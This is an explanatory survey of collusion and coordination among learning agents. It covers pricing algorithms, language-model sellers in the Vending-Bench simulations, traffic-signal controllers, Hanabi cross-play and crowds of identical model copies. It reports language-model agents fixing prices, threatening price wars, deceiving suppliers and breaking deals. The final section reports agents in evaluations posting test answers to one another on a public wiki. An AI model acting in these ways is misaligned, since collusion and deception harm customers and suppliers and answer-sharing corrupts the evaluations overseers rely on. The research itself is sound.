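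Lin and colleagues then studied sellers that could divide a market between them. Two firms produced two goods, A and B, and chose how much of each to supply. One firm made A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the other had the opposite costs. The price of each good was 100 − Q/2, where Q was the total supplied. In the competitive equilibrium, both firms sell both goods at 63.3 and earn 1,444 each. If each firm sells only the good it makes more cheaply, at the monopoly price of 70, each earns 1,800.

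In one run with two copies of the model GPT-4.1, each firm ended up with a whole market to itself. *Consumer surplus*, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid, was 27 percent below the competitive level. The models could not send messages, but they received the results of the previous 15 rounds and kept written plans. Several other models also divided the markets, but only some reduced supply enough to harm customers.

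Neither firm re-entered a market after leaving it, although at the monopoly price a firm could have earned an extra 200 in one round by supplying 20 units of the other's good. Lin and colleagues suggest that the models stayed out because they expected retaliation. They would also have stayed out if each model just kept doing what had worked. Forcing a firm to re-enter, like the forced price cuts in the Q-learning experiment, could distinguish between the two explanations.

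When language models can send messages, many of them openly propose price agreements. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes eight-round auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all run by language models. Each agent was instructed to maximise its profit and told how to send messages, but was given no suggestions about what to write. The model o3 then graded the transcripts for illegal conduct on a scale of 10. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 percent for Grok 4. These scores depend on the judgement of o3, which was also one of the models tested, but the quoted messages include plain proposals to fix minimum prices and take turns winning.

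The best-known case comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models. In its Vending-Bench simulation, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had coordinated prices with competitors run by other models. Futurism reported that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that Claude wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" Accounts differ on how many competitors joined. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions one, while Inc. quotes a message in which Claude told another competitor about its coordination with the GPT-5.2 agent.

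Results with later models have varied:

- In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models. In one run it agreed to a proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. It also often threatened a price war against sellers that went below the agreed price.
- In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this wide would still appear in about one such comparison in ten. In five Arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did.
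- In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among those three models in four Arena games, although all three deceived suppliers.

A round in the summer of 2026 showed how fragile an agreement can be. According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded two competitors to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, when all three were paying $1.50 a bottle, and then immediately charged $2.14. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also reports that the model soon sold below the minimum it had suggested. Customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest option, so a one-cent cut could almost triple a seller's sales while lowering its margin from 65 cents to 64. The Q-learners never made an agreement, yet their prices were more stable because each had learned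 to respond to a cut, which discouraged undercutting. Opus 4.8's threats of a price war serve the same purpose.

These models came from different companies and had not trained together, but they could negotiate. The Vending-Bench cases therefore show that separately trained agents can form a cartel by email, whereas Q-learners and traffic signals adapt without exchanging messages.

### What collusion between signals would require

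Traffic signals have no customers to overcharge, so they could collude only if their rewards left out some of the harm they caused. Some rewards do, including the one Chen and colleagues used, which leaves out cars queued more than 50 metres back and so counts only about seven cars in a lane.

Suppose junctions A and B are at opposite ends of a short road. Each lets cars in from outside and sends them towards the other. The detectors count at most seven cars on the outer roads, but they count every car on the road between the junctions. If a junction releases its outside traffic, its counted outside queue falls from seven cars to two, and ten more cars join the queue at the other junction. The table shows both junctions' rewards, with A's first.

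| | B holds cars outside | B releases them |
|---|---|---|
| A holds cars outside | −7, −7 | −17, −2 |
| A releases them | −2, −17 | −12, −12 |

A's reward for the current period is higher if it releases its cars, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Yet both would do better if both held back, though the queues outside, which their rewards don't count, would keep growing. The incentives have the same structure as in the pricing market. Holding back can last only if each junction responds when the other stops holding back and if γ is at least 0.5. The signals that Zhang, Jin and colleagues trained would just meet the second condition, with a γ of about 0.53 per one-minute cycle. Each junction would also have to detect the other's change from the cars that arrive, which is harder than reading a competitor's price because traffic varies at random.

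Two junctions could both keep the main road green while the side-street queues ran past the detectors. This would be collusion if each signal's gain depended on the other doing the same, and if the pattern broke a rule made to protect the waiting drivers, such as a maximum red time. Starving the side streets is not enough by itself, because one junction can gain from it alone. The first priority rule that Lämmer and Helbing tested, for example, starved the side streets at a single busy junction.

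The signal experiments by Song, Goel, Zhang and their colleagues measured queues, travel times and capacity. They were not designed to detect retaliation, so they neither show collusion between signals nor rule it out. A direct test could copy the one for pricing programs. Researchers would force one of two trained junctions to let in the cars it was holding outside the network for a few cycles, then check whether the other did the same and whether both later went back to holding cars. Counting all the cars waiting outside would show whether the junctions had kept their measured queues short by making those drivers wait.

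### Possible remedies

Calvano and colleagues changed the market in several ways that bear on how to prevent collusion.

| Market | Share of the possible extra profit |
|---|---|
| Two equal sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, one with half the other's costs | 76% |
| Two sellers, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

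Adding competitors reduced collusion, though with three sellers the figure went back up to about 75 percent when the programs explored more. Differences in sellers' costs reduced collusion less, but we can infer little from this about mixing different learning methods. In Vending-Bench, models from different companies still formed cartels, which suggests that diversity is a weak protection where agents can negotiate.

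Turnover among sellers weakened collusion more than any other change that Calvano and colleagues list. When one seller came and went, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average, punishments became mild and price cuts were often profitable. Part of the effect may be slower learning, because the programs also had larger tables to fill in and a less predictable market. A related test is to match pricing agents with new rivals after training. For evidence from human markets, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, cite research on French mobile phone companies. Three incumbents had avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth company entered in 2012, and then all three launched low-cost brands.

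A market operator could also punish high prices. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Chica and colleagues with Q-learners that set prices for competing platforms. The researchers added a penalty to the learning update whenever a platform's price exceeded the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. An outside operator would have to impose this as a fine, since it cannot edit a company's learning program. The rule does not penalize platforms that all charge the same high price, because none is above the average. It probably works by penalizing the first platform to raise its price.

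Hiding prices would make it harder for sellers to detect and punish a price cut. The Q-learners without memory, which could not react to past prices, ended up charging close to competitive prices. However, Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which collusion persisted even though the agents could not see each other's prices. Blocking messages would probably have prevented the agreements in Vending-Bench, but it would not affect sellers that collude without exchanging messages.

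Competition authorities also offer *leniency*, immunity or a lower fine for the first cartel member to confess. Idowu and colleagues propose an equivalent for AI agents. Evidence from Vending-Bench on whether such risks deter collusion is anecdotal and mixed. In the run with the 34 percent price rise, Opus 4.8 considered that a competitor might report it through a tool for flagging unfair behaviour, and joined the cartel anyway. In another case it declined to collude because collusion was risky and probably against the rules. Companies can also easily evade sanctions on a particular agent by replacing a banned model with a slightly altered copy.

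The theorem by Nisan and Zerah suggests a remedy, which is to let only domination-avoiding programs set prices. Companies would have little reason to adopt them voluntarily if programs with more foresight earned more. Extending the requirement to other agents would also have a drawback, because foresight supports useful restraint as well as collusion. For example, a junction that judged each cycle separately would keep sending cars onto the road ahead until that road was full.

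## What happens when agents trained apart meet

Researchers usually test learning traffic signals and pricing programs with their training partners. Agents from different companies have not trained together. Whether they coordinate depends on how much of each agent's behaviour suits the task itself and how much suits only its training partners.

### Two equally good timings

Suppose a road carries equal traffic in both directions, and its signals can give a green wave to only one direction. Two neighbouring junctions score 1 if they favour the same direction and 0 if they don't. If they learn side by side, small chance differences tip both towards one direction, and they score 1. Another training run with a different random seed is just as likely to settle on the other direction.

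Cross-play pairs controllers from different training runs. Researchers arrange the scores in a grid, with rows for the run that trained the first junction's controller and columns for the run that trained the second's. Partners on the diagonal come from the same run, and here they all score 1. The cross-play score is the average of the other cells, which is 0.5 here because half of those pairs match by luck.

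Junctions trained in separate runs are much less likely to all match in a longer row. If 13 junctions each come from a different run, the chance that the other 12 all match the first is (1/2)¹², or 1 in 4,096. Heavier traffic in one direction would help, because most runs would then settle on the better wave. If 90 percent of them do, two junctions from different runs match 82 percent of the time, but 13 all match only 25 percent of the time.

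Each direction in this example is a *convention*. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) takes the term from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it for a regularity that solves a coordination problem and then sustains itself. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports a similar experiment with a small card game, in which one player sees a hidden hand and has to signal it to the others through its actions. Over 30 training runs with different random starting points, some learned one signalling convention and some the other, and players from runs with different conventions failed to coordinate when they played together.

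### Hanabi and Other-Play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposes a training method for agents that will work with partners they didn't train with. It introduces the method with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine better levers and score 1. Agents from different runs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would do far better choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that differs from the rest.

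Ordinary training looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected return J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all relabellings φ that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers for one of the players. An agent can then no longer rely on its partner to choose "the third lever", but the 0.9 lever stays where it is. Agents trained this way scored 0.9 with their training partners and with strangers alike.

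The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and they give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank. They have to play the cards of each colour in order. The five colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them during training. For each training method, they trained 12 agents (four network designs with three random seeds each) and had every pair play 10,000 games.

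| Training method | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard, with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard, with practice at predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good in the first column. The standard agents had developed private codes. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another run read the same hint as "play your second card". Shuffling the colours removes only codes that depend on a particular colour. One agent trained with Other-Play still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Practice at predicting cards helped even more than Other-Play did, probably because it made agents act on what they knew about the cards.

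Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two of the agents. People averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an ordinarily trained agent. The ordinary agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Agents that cooperate well with unfamiliar agents trained with the same algorithm can still do poorly with a different kind of partner, so this form of cross-play is a fairly easy test.

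Coordination is also harder in larger groups. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents averaged 23.98 in three-player Hanabi with partners from their own training run, and 17.36 when the three players came from different runs. The paper's method starts by training agents to read a partner's past actions only for their literal content, so they can't develop codes. The gap has since almost closed. According to Hayler and colleagues, the best current methods for playing with unfamiliar partners score above 24, compared with more than 20 for experienced human players. These methods rely on designers who know the game and plan for unfamiliar partners.

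### Sellers with new rivals

When strangers fail to coordinate in Hanabi, every player loses, but the same failure between sellers would benefit customers. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested for this failure with the kind of Q-learning sellers that Calvano and colleagues had studied. They trained 250 pairs at each of eight cost levels, with 20 possible prices. By the end of training, the sellers captured 70 to 87 percent of the possible extra profit from collusion, depending on the cost level. The sellers also punished price cuts and then returned to high prices.

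The researchers then froze the policies and matched a seller from one pair with a seller from another. The two pairs had trained in identical markets and differed only in their random seeds. On average, the sellers' profits fell to about the level of ordinary competition. Running the frozen policies for longer did not bring the extra profit back.

To find out why, Eschenbaum and colleagues traced where each combination of prices led. With frozen policies, the last two prices determine the next two, so a pair of sellers always ends up at a fixed pair of prices or in a repeating cycle. In one example, they swapped partners between two pairs that had settled on the same high price. The new pairs had several possible endpoints, and the old high price was not among them. Each seller had learned its own sequence of punishment and recovery, which worked only with a partner that had learned the matching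 one.

Differences in starting prices may explain part of the drop. The rematched sellers started from randomly chosen prices, while the researchers measured the original pairs after they had settled. At least one original pair failed to return to its high price from some starting points. Restarting all the original pairs at random prices would show how much of the drop comes from the new rival.

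When the new rival also had different costs, the extra profit fell by 72 percent on average. Most of what remained went to the seller with the lower costs. Sellers that kept updating their policies after the rematch eventually returned to a high level of collusion, but only after many more rounds. The original training had taken more than 2 million rounds on average, which is nearly four years if prices change once a minute.

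Eschenbaum and colleagues also trained sellers that observed only their own last price, not their rival's. At the higher cost levels, these sellers also learned high prices, and unlike the earlier sellers, they kept them with new partners. The researchers conclude that companies could make collusion robust by agreeing on how to design their algorithms, even if each then trained its own, and that regulators should watch for such agreements.

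However, these sellers were probably not colluding through threats. A frozen seller that observes only its own last price sets the same sequence of prices from a given starting price, whoever its rival is, and it cannot punish a price cut that it does not observe. Its high prices look more like the result of faulty learning. They fell when the researchers let the sellers continue to learn, though customers would overpay until then.

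The rematch result weakens the case that companies' pricing programs will collude as soon as they meet in a real market. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that researchers still dispute how serious a threat self-learning pricing programs pose. The result is less reassuring for programs that can exchange messages, since language models from different companies formed cartels by email in the Vending-Bench simulation.

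### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Language models already have general knowledge when they first meet, which could help them choose the same convention. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a game called Cat & Dog, in which two players share all points. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall. She can switch on a light that the other player, Bob, can see, or leave it off, and neither choice changes the score. She can also remove the wall, which loses 5 points, or end the game, which gains 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, which gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess, which gains half a point.

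If Alice and Bob both know that "light on" means "cat", they score 10 every time. The opposite code works just as well, so strangers have no basis for choosing one code over the other. Suppose Alice uses the light and Bob reads it correctly with probability p. The expected score is 10p − 10(1 − p), which exceeds the 5 points from removing the wall only if p is above 0.75. With a stranger, p is 0.5, so Alice should remove the wall.

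The researchers asked five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to write programs that play both roles, and told them the programs would have to work with unfamiliar partners. The researchers then repeated the test with a short set of shared principles, which told the models to avoid any signalling code that they could swap for an equivalent one.

| Who wrote Bob's program | Average score | With shared principles |
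|---|---|---|
| Same model, same run as Alice's | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| Same model, another run | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| A different model | −0.51 | 4.46 |

Without the principles, most programs used the light. Many put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant "cat". Others treated the light as a binary digit, with "off" as 0, and reached the opposite code. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were consistent enough to score above 9.5 when paired with other runs of the same model, but they had the two lowest averages when paired with other models. The same-model averages are rough because they come from only three pairs of programs per model.

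Models that chose each move directly made similar mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro recognised in its reasoning that any code would be arbitrary but chose one anyway. Newer models did not reliably do better. Playing Alice, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in none of its games at low reasoning effort and in 74 percent at high effort, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in at most 11 percent. With the shared principles, all 16 pairings of four models scored 5 in every game, although each pairing played only five games.

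The principles also lowered some scores. In a ten-round version of the game, partners can work out a code from the results of early rounds and then earn up to 100 points. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points without the principles and exactly 50 with them, because they gave up points for certainty in every round. Repeated rounds help unfamiliar partners only if at least one of them can adapt, and programs written by different models averaged only 25 points without the principles.

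Language models are still weak partners in harder games. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the strongest models averaged about 15 points in full Hanabi, even though software made logical deductions for them and the scoring rule was more lenient than usual.

Letting agents talk to each other does not remove the problem either. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of language models a six-by-six maze, with about half the cells hidden from each model. The models could write anything to each other but had to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both halves of the map. In one failed game, the first agent gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The start and goal lay on the diagonal, where both readings give the same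 cell, so the opening messages did not reveal the mistake.

In mixed pairs, the result depended heavily on which model spoke first. Stronger models such as o3 began by defining their coordinates, stating the starting position and asking for the missing cells. Davidson and colleagues closed much of the gap by having a stronger model write the opening messages before a weaker one took over. A convention does not have to be a natural choice if one side states it clearly and the other understands and adopts it.

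Sometimes the labels in a game do supply a natural choice. Another of Hayler and colleagues' games also had two equally good codes, but its cards were numbered 1 and 2 and its actions had letters. Almost every program paired A with 1 and C with 2, and programs written by different models averaged 9.5 out of 10. But two natural choices can compete. When one lever paid slightly more and another had a big red arrow, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one that paid more.

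### What a road settles for strangers

For traffic signals, the road itself can serve the same purpose as such labels. On the earlier example road, a platoon takes 36 seconds to cover the 500 metres between two junctions. Starting the second junction's green 20 seconds after the first's does not become a good choice just because both controllers are used to it, so two teams that had never met would have reason to arrive at the same delay.

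The second junction may not even need information about the delay. A controller that turns its light green for approaching cars can respond to a platoon regardless of what controls the first junction, which could be another company's policy or a fixed timetable. In Hanabi, by contrast, a hint conveys only its literal content unless the players share a code.

Some parts of a signal's behaviour could still depend on its training partner:

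- On a two-way road with equal traffic, the choice of direction is arbitrary, as in the example with 13 junctions.
- Controllers may have learned different rhythms. If one repeats its greens every 60 seconds and the other every 80, a platoon meets the same point in the second junction's cycle only once every 240 seconds.
- A controller may have met only short platoons. If its neighbour always released ten cars, it may have learned to end its green after about 20 seconds, which would cut a platoon of twenty cars in half.
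- On short roads, a tightly matched timing may work only if both junctions use it, and a controller that relied on its neighbour to hold cars back could cause spillback with a neighbour that doesn't.

Signals that respond to traffic can correct some of these mismatches as they happen. So separately trained signals should coordinate best on one-way roads of moderate length, where platoons stay together and the queue rarely reaches the upstream junction. This is a prediction based on how the signals work, and the studies described so far do not test it directly.

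### Signal policies on new roads

The closest existing tests run a trained policy on a road network it was not trained on. Chen and colleagues trained their CROSS controller and two earlier learning methods, GESA and Unicorn, on three artificial networks, then ran each without further training on traffic data from Jinan and Hangzhou. The table shows average trip times in seconds on the hardest training network and on three of the five real-world datasets.

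| Method | Artificial 5×5 grid (used in training) | Jinan 1 (new) | Jinan 3 (new) | Hangzhou 1 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROSS | 344 | 314 | 303 | 356 |
| Unicorn | 391 | 593 | 528 | 458 |
| GESA | 1,130 | 342 | 321 | 374 |
| Max-pressure | 817 | 288 | 277 | 332 |
| Fixed timetable | 711 | 462 | 419 | 575 |

Trips on the training grid took less than half as long with CROSS as with the max-pressure rule. On all five new datasets, though, trips took 7 to 10 percent longer with CROSS than with max-pressure. Unicorn was second best on the training grid but worse than a fixed timetable on all three Jinan datasets. The averages leave out cars that had not finished their trips, so they understate trip times for methods that left many cars stuck.

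Performance on the training network was thus a poor guide to performance elsewhere, much as Hanabi scores with a training partner were a poor guide to scores with new partners. The max-pressure rule is not trained, so it cannot pick up habits that way. Its advantage on the new networks might also come from traffic that suits it, since the test changed both the roads and the demand.

Network size also affects how well a trained controller handles changed conditions. Shi, Devailly and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*, trained a controller on a network of 3 junctions and tested it on one of 30. They adjusted the traffic so that average queues were similar in both networks, then doubled the number of cars. Performance fell more in the large network, as it did when sensors failed. Their own method combines two ways of estimating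 returns and represents roads, cars and signals as a graph, so that one policy can run on networks of any shape, including parts of Luxembourg and Manhattan.

All the junctions in the CROSS tests still ran the same policy, as did those on the 13-junction road of Song and colleagues. These transfer tests moved a policy to a new road, whereas cross-play would pair it with a different policy on the same road.

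### A cross-play test for signals

None of the signal studies described so far combines learned controllers from different training runs, algorithms or vendors, or places a learned controller next to a fixed-time one to measure how well they work together. The experiment would be fairly easy, because researchers already train independent learners that each have their own network. They would only need to load those networks from different runs.

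A first version could use five junctions on one road. Researchers would train ten teams of independent learners that differ only in their random seeds, and ten more with a second algorithm. They would then freeze the policies and compare five kinds of team:

- the original teams;
- teams whose members come from different runs of one algorithm;
- teams that alternate between the two algorithms;
- teams in which every second junction follows a fixed timetable;
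- teams in which every second junction follows the max-pressure rule.

Each controller should stay at the position on the road where it trained, so that only its neighbours change. All teams should receive the same cars at the same times and start from an empty road. Restarting the original teams this way avoids the ambiguity in the pricing experiment.

For the teams made up entirely of learned controllers, a simple measure of the damage is

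loss = (T_mixed − T_original) / (T_fixed − T_original),

where T is the average travel time and T_fixed comes from a road on which every junction follows the timetable. If the original team averages 200 seconds, the mixed team 220 and the timetable 300, mixing has cost a fifth of the benefit of learning. Because an average can hide occasional gridlock, researchers should also report the worst runs, the share of cars that never stop, and how often a queue blocks the junction behind it. Teams that include timetable or max-pressure junctions need a further comparison, with the same junctions fixed but the learned controllers trained beside them from the start.

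Repeating the test on different roads would show what the signals rely on. If they coordinate mostly through platoons, the loss should be small on a one-way road with junctions 700 metres apart and close to zero at 2,000 metres, where the junctions hardly affect each other. It should be larger on a two-way road with equal traffic, where the choice of which direction to favour is arbitrary, and on short roads, where it matters whether a neighbouring signal holds traffic back. A large loss on the one-way road would mean that even there the signals had adapted to one another's particular behaviour.

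Finally, the researchers could let the mixed teams keep learning and record how long they take to match the original teams. The rematched sellers needed so many rounds that relearning in a live market looked impractical. Signals might recover faster, because every platoon provides new evidence about the neighbour's timing, but their mistakes would delay drivers in the meantime.

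## Many copies of one model

Many agents that serve different users run on the same underlying model. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of AI assistants that work for different people but share one online service, which accepts only a limited number of requests. The assistants exchange no messages, but if they are copies of one model, they are likely to react to the same situation in the same way and may all send their requests at once.

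Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measure this similarity by the *agreement rate*, the probability that two agents choose the same option. If each copy chooses option k with probability pₖ, independently of the other, the rate is

A = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ².

If two agents choose the same option with probability A, their expected score is A when they earn a point for matching and 1 − A when they earn a point for differing. Copies that always choose the same option therefore score 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second. Copies that choose independently at random among ten options have expected scores of 0.1 and 0.9.

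### Matching is easier than spreading out

Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 language models and 301 people 12 open questions, such as to name a city or a colour. Some had to give any valid answer, some had to give the same answer as an unseen partner, and some had to give a different one. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
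|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models adjusted their answers to the goal. When they could name any positive number, about 6 percent of their answers were 1, and when they had to match, 79 percent were. When they had to differ, they looked for obscure answers, which fails if the other copy thinks of the same one. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average, but asking it to list many valid answers and pick one at random helped. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and those that reasoned before answering were better at differing.

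A group of searchers also needs to spread out. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b searched a hidden grid of 101 by 101 cells for the highest payoff. Each copy could see the results of three neighbours. By default, the copies began at the centre of the grid, so their first guesses largely duplicated one another. Adding one sentence that told each copy to choose its first cell at random raised the group's average payoff. The gain was more than three times the difference in average payoff between the best and worst of eight communication networks.

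### Two roads and one warning

Congestion makes a failure to spread out costly. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose between two identical roads every morning for 60 rounds. All the agents were copies of GPT-5.4 mini. If n of the N drivers take a road, each of them needs

20 + 80 n/N minutes.

With 25 drivers on each road, everyone needs 60 minutes. If a share p of the drivers takes one road, the average over all drivers is

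p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)²,

so the average rises with the square of the imbalance. Drivers who each flipped a fair coin would average 60.8 minutes.

Each agent received the rules, its own roads and travel times from the previous five days, and a daily broadcast that was the same for everyone. In every prompt, the researchers also asked the agent to consider how other drivers might react. They compared four broadcasts, with ten runs of each.

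| Daily broadcast | Agents taking the road that was emptier the day before | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 69% | 71 min |
| A tip naming yesterday's emptier road | 54% | 64 min |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 4% | 95 min |

Without a broadcast, the crowd moved back and forth between the two roads. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road and 21 on the other. The next day all 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, so the split became 2 to 48. From then on, nearly everyone switched roads every day.

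The bare tip worked best because about half the agents followed it. The warning said that many drivers were expected to switch to the named road and might congest it. This led almost all the agents to avoid the road, so it stayed nearly empty and the next day's broadcast named it again.

At a split of 47 to 3, drivers on the crowded road need 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. A single driver who switched would be the fourth on the other road and would need 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes. The crowded state is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, unlike the poor joint choices in the climbing game. Yet on an average day only 7 percent of the agents changed roads. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs to round 100, and none of the groups left the crowded state.

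The average travel time fell from 95 to 86 minutes when the broadcast added yesterday's travel times to the tip and warning, but two of the five groups stayed stuck on one road. In round 31, the broadcast replaced the tip and warning with travel times alone. Nearly everyone first moved to the empty road and jammed it, but the average then fell to between 67 and 74 minutes in rounds 36 to 50.

Sending the warning to only some of the agents worked better than sending it to all or none. The averages below are for groups of 20 in which the other agents received yesterday's travel times.

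| Agents warned, out of 20 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average travel time (min) | 71 | 65 | 69 | 80 | 95 |

The warning gives some of the copies a reason to act differently from the rest. About 70 percent of the agents that receive travel times choose the emptier road, compared with 4 percent of those that receive the warning. If a share x gets the warning and each group keeps its usual response, traffic splits evenly when 0.70(1 − x) + 0.04x = 0.5, which gives x ≈ 0.30. This is close to the share with the best result in the table.

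### Other models under the same warning

The full lock-in did not occur with every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also followed the tip less often after a warning, but average travel time rose by only about 3 and 5 minutes. To explain this, Ezaki and colleagues split the average travel time into

60 + 160 [ (f̄ − ½)² + Var(f) ],

where f is the share of agents taking the previously emptier road on a given day and f̄ is its average over time. For Claude, f̄ fell from 0.26 to 0.13, which added 12.5 minutes. But f also varied less from day to day, which saved 9.8 minutes.

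Reasoning before answering had opposite effects on two models. With the warning, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 minutes at low reasoning effort and 75 at medium, compared with 91.5 without reasoning in matching runs, and no group got stuck. The newer GPT-6 Luna got stuck in all ten runs at its default reasoning setting, including five with only the tip and no warning. Most of its stated reasons already mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, so the warning was not needed to prompt such reasoning, which is useful only if the other drivers do not all reason the same way.

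Ezaki and colleagues did not test the obvious remedy of mixing models from different companies, and their figures suggest that it might not be enough. Under the warning, Claude and Gemini each followed the tip 13 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 4 percent. If a group contained equal numbers of all three and each kept its own rate, f̄ would be 0.10 and the average travel time at least 86 minutes. Mixing models helps here only if some of them tend to choose the named road.

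Older research on crowded resources also found that the kind of diversity matters. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), simple adaptive agents can keep demand close to capacity if their strategies are diverse and uncorrelated. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with room for only some of them. Agents that used different models and learned overloaded the resource more often than agents that flipped independent coins when there was room for fewer than about half of them, and less often when there was more room.

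This does not show that identical models are safer. The coin-flippers each tried to use the resource with a probability equal to its capacity divided by the number of agents, so their designer had tuned them to the problem. Identical agents that learned did worst when capacity was scarce. The language models in the experiment were also very small and old, with at most 410 million parameters, and a separate program turned their predictions into choices.

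### People on the same roads

People playing the two-road game stayed close to balance. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people for 12 groups of 20 and paid a bonus for short travel times. Travel times averaged about 62 minutes, both when players saw yesterday's travel times and when they saw the tip and warning. Independent coin flips would give the same average, but the players were not choosing at random. Some usually followed the broadcast's hint and others usually avoided it, and these tendencies lasted through the session. On average, 51 percent took the previously emptier road. Among 100 copies of GPT-5.4 mini that received the warning, 98 followed the tip in fewer than a tenth of the rounds.

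Another 240 people then shared the roads with agents in 24 groups of 20, all with the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many. The agents did not know that people were playing.

| Agents in the group | People following the tip | Average for people | Average for agents | Average for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min |
| 10 | 83% | 57 min | 67 min | 62 min |
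| 15 | 91% | 44 min | 80 min | 71 min |

People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. They seem to have learned to do this from their travel times, since they guessed the number of agents poorly. In groups with 5 agents, they estimated on average that 63 percent of the players were AI.

With 15 agents on one road, the five people could do little more to help the group. If all five people take the other road, they need 40 minutes and the agents still need 80. A single agent that joined them would need 44 minutes. The group average of 71 minutes was much better than the 96 minutes in groups made up only of agents, but the people were about 37 minutes faster than the agents. If the agents had been driving on behalf of clients, the clients would have lost time by delegating the choice.

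The comparison between people and agents is inexact because the two kinds of groups played at different times and with different incentives, and the people in the mixed groups were not randomly assigned to group types. The agents' choices, however, hardly differed between the mixed groups and the agent-only groups.

### Agents that copied one another on a wiki

Similar behaviour helps when agents need a common language. In May and June 2026, agents in OpenAI's evaluations left one another notes on a small German wiki. They were taking a timed test with five or six rounds of questions, each requiring a number from a public statistics website. Many runs received the same series of questions but started at different times or moved at different speeds, so an agent on the fourth question could write down its questions and answers, and an agent still on the second could use them to prepare. OpenAI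 has acknowledged the episode. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since found more sites where agents appear to have gathered.

The notes contained answers, requests for answers and progress reports. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) classifies 31.6 percent of the edits as messages of this kind. One reads "R3 confirmed, urgent status request for next cohort", where R3 is the third round.

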